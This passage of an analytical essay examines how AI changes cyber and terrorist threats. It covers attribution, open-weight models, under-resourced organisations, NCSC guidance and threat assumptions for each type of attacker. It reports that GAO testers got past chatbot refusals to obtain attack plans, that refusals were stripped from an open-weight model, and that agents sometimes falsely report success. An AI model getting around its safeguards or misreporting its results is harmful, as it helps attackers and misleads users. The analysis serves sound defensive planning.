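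Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, expect AI to make attackers harder to identify. Investigators look for reused malicious software, working hours that suggest a time zone, and governments that would benefit from the attack. But an AI agent can write new code and work all night. Once individuals can carry out attacks that used to require a state's resources, asking which government benefits also becomes less useful.

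The attacks of autumn 2026 support this only in part. The person suspected of attacking South Korean banks left many clues, and the ARTEX framework leaves its name behind. However, so many groups now use ARTEX that an investigator who finds it learns little about who was responsible.

In late November an AI-assisted attack disabled online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that on the fifth day millions of benefit claimants still couldn't use many of the services, and the government had not said who was responsible. Officials may have had a suspect they didn't want to name.

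Even a government that correctly identifies its attacker may have little to retaliate against. It can threaten another state's economy, diplomats and military bases, but a gang that loses its rented servers can rent more. Arrest remains possible, and Murphy and Stone cite an alleged Chinese hacker caught while travelling in Italy. Governments also restrain hackers at home when an attack might cause diplomatic trouble, but they can do so only if they know who the hackers are.

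The line between states and criminals isn't always clear either. In *The Proxy Problem*, a paper from the London defence and security research institute RUSI, Joe Caluori and Claudia Wallner describe how hostile states recruit criminals and other expendable people to act for them in Britain. If police arrest one, the state can recruit another. A threat model that treats states and criminals as separate groups could leave out a gang that gets its money and targets from a government.

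### Police powers over downloaded models

Police investigating the misuse of a closed model can ask its developer for records. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted a Cambodia-based network that used ChatGPT for investment and romance scams. If the network had run a downloaded model, no developer would have had records of its conversations or been able to cut off its access.

In RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, George Balston acknowledges that most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models. But he wants Britain to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before their use in serious crime becomes routine. He argues that police, policymakers and researchers should use the time until then to build relationships, write guidance and develop the necessary capabilities.

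If a suspect used a downloaded model, the evidence is likely to be on their own computer or with a company that rents out computing power. British law has separate rules for obtaining records from communications companies and for hacking into a suspect's equipment. The rules for communications companies may not clearly cover a company that only hosts somebody else's model, and investigators would do better to settle that before an urgent case. But clearer powers help much less when the police have no suspect and the attack leaves no indication of whose computer to search.

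### Organisations with old systems and few staff

Many organisations have stayed safe largely because attacking them wasn't worth the trouble. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install updates. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

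Suppose a break-in takes $5,000 of a skilled person's time, has a one in ten chance of success and would bring in a $20,000 ransom. The expected return is $2,000, so a sensible criminal looks elsewhere. If AI reduces the cost to $200, the same attack has an expected profit of $1,800. The company has become a target without changing anything. (These numbers are also invented.)

Murphy and Stone describe a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, which found that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the increase tends to help attackers if overall investment is low and defenders if it is high. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, but a fixed system has a limited number of flaws, so a defender who keeps investing leaves fewer to find.

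For example, if a defender has fixed half the flaws in a system and an attacker finds five at random, the chance that at least one still works is about 97 per cent. If the defender has fixed 99 per cent, the chance is about 5 per cent. A large technology company may be able to fix 99 per cent of its flaws. An organisation that spends almost nothing on security will stay near half, however good the defensive tools on the market become.

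The 2017 breach at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, shows that lack of money isn't the only obstacle to fixing security flaws. The company learned in March of a serious flaw in software it used and started repairs within days, but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans, and Equifax didn't notice for 76 days. Auditors had earlier told the company to automate its updates and keep an accurate list of its systems, but it had done neither.

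Murphy and Stone think AI could have helped, since it can keep such a list up to date and might have found the forgotten application. They also expect AI to improve code review and the detection of suspicious traffic, and eventually to give defenders a decisive advantage in spotting intruders. But each organisation has to fit these tools to its own systems, which takes staff and money. If many organisations wait until after an attack to start hiring, there may not be enough qualified people.

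Better commercial software helps even a neglected organisation if it installs the updates, but it does not protect programs that the organisation wrote itself. An NCSC assessment of the threat up to 2027 similarly predicted a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large number that become more vulnerable.

### The British advice of December 2026

On 1 December, after two OpenAI models broke into the British government's hardened test network, the NCSC told organisations to reconsider their threat models. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". He advised them to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

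Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. He cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

According to Help Net Security, the NCSC advises organisations to start by reducing what an attacker can reach. They should disconnect services that don't need the internet, know who is responsible for each remaining one, and put these behind a login system or private network. The NCSC also recommends using passkeys where possible, which leave no password to steal, and rehearsing the response to a break-in. It tells organisations to treat old internet-facing systems that nobody can monitor or update as possibly already compromised until they can replace them. New Zealand's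 NCSC goes further and tells organisations to assume they will be compromised.

These measures don't depend on who is attacking, which is useful when identification is slow. But some go far beyond what many organisations do now. The NCSC wants them to deal with flaws within hours, whereas fewer than a third of businesses in the earlier survey even aimed for two weeks. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Haigh as saying that "what is new is the urgency". For a small charity without a security team, though, the realistic steps are probably to turn on automatic updates, disconnect what it doesn't need and keep a backup that an intruder can't reach.

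### Predictions about a first major attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack enabled by AI may happen.

The computer scientist Stephen Casper thinks a major AI-enabled terrorist attack will happen eventually, meaning one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (Harvard Gazette, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, 2026). He expects a cyber, biological or chemical attack by people using either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. He sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now".

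A cyberattack could plausibly meet the damage threshold. The 2017 WannaCry malware, which the US government attributed to North Korea, caused more than $4 billion in losses without using AI. Casper is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, because there is less open research and no major incident to learn from.

His expectation about the model would be wrong if attackers succeeded with a well-protected closed one. Tests by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, show that this could happen. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that GAO investigators got a workable attack plan from each of four leading chatbots in under twelve hours. All four services refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but the investigators got around these measures each time.

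The GAO plans involved car bombs and drone attacks on the electrical grid, and developers may have weaker safeguards against these than against biological weapons. The first major AI-assisted attack could be a better-planned bombing, which the Belfer predictions do not cover because they concern cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

The British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism scored how consistently AI models refuse terrorist requests. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100, and a version with its refusals removed scored about 3, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so its answers may not have been much use to an attacker, but the same technique also removes refusals from stronger open-weight models.

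### The case for keeping states at the centre

Skilled state groups may benefit most from AI tools that are available to everyone. A guest commentary published by RUSI argues that if attackers and defenders have comparable AI tools, the advantage goes to whoever has what AI still lacks, such as niche human expertise or a person inside the target. State agencies have more of these than gangs do. Vapor Panda's espionage campaign with ARTEX supports this argument.

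The NCSC's annual report also emphasizes state attackers. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* says the agency expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure over the next two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states. A power company should therefore still plan mainly for states. That advice is less useful to a savings bank, since one person probably carried out the South Korean attacks. State groups can gain the most from AI, but it can also make smaller attackers dangerous to targets that no state cares about.

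Another argument is that very few people want to cause mass harm. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) finds limited evidence that AI has given terrorists significant new abilities. Terrorists tend to choose cheap, reliable technology, such as the parking timer the Provisional IRA used in its bombs. In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian likewise expect AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

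Existing terrorist groups are nonetheless using AI for more than propaganda. Antonia Juelich, a co-author of the Belfer paper, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, she reports that they used leading models to make bombs more lethal, operate captured weapons and study failed attacks. None of this amounted to a mass-casualty attack made possible by AI. The interviews show that AI can make people who already have intent and some weapons more effective, but they rely on the former members' own accounts of how much it helped.

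Mass murderers are rare, which is good evidence that a wave of biological attacks is unlikely but poor evidence about cybercrime, where the usual motive is money. Glazzard and his co-authors themselves think that AI-enabled cyberattacks by hostile states and organised criminals could be a greater risk than AI-enabled terrorism. Criminals can also do far more harm than they intend. The gang that attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, in 2021 said it had not wanted to cause social disruption, but the attack led to panic buying of petrol across the American South.

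Sceptics are also right that a test of an autonomous model doesn't measure how much it would help a novice. The testers of the hardened network did not measure help to human attackers. Professional investigators produced the GAO plans, and experts confirmed that they were viable, but nobody compared them with what the same investigators could have produced from a web search. According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism's score measures only what a model will provide, so it leaves open whether anyone could carry out an attack with it.

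This objection is strong for biology. In the best laboratory trial, AI did not clearly help novices complete the core tasks, though the models tested are now old. For hacking, the gap between what the model can do and what a novice can do with it is smaller, because an agent can carry out the attack as well as explain it. The user still has to set up the software, choose a target and recognise when the agent falsely reports success. The South Korean case suggests that a small attacker can succeed, but it doesn't show what a complete beginner could do.

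### What to assume about each attacker

The evidence supports different assumptions for different attackers:

| Attacker | What a defender should assume | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State groups | They can attack hundreds of organisations at once, and may get past good defences if they want a particular target badly enough | Strong for scale, from Vapor Panda's campaign. Weaker for hardened targets, because the tests had no human defenders |
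| Criminal gangs | They will try any organisation with an exposed weakness, however small or obscure | Fairly strong, from extortion cases and the rise in attacks reported by Britain and Japan |
| Lone individuals | Some can break into a poorly defended company, but most attempts will fail | Moderate, from one probable case in South Korea and several failed campaigns |
| Terrorist groups | AI will improve familiar attacks before it makes new kinds possible | Moderate for familiar attacks, from the Boko Haram interviews. Weak for biological ones, because the best trial used older models |

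An organisation doesn't need equal protection against all four types of attacker. Every organisation connected to the internet should be able to withstand an automated search for old flaws and stolen passwords, because gangs and individuals can now afford to run one against anybody. Protection against a patient state group costs far more, and makes sense for a ministry, a power company or a software supplier to either, but not for most small businesses.

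These assumptions should also have a review date. The entry for lone individuals is the most likely to need revision in 2027, when an open-weight model may match the models that broke into the hardened network.
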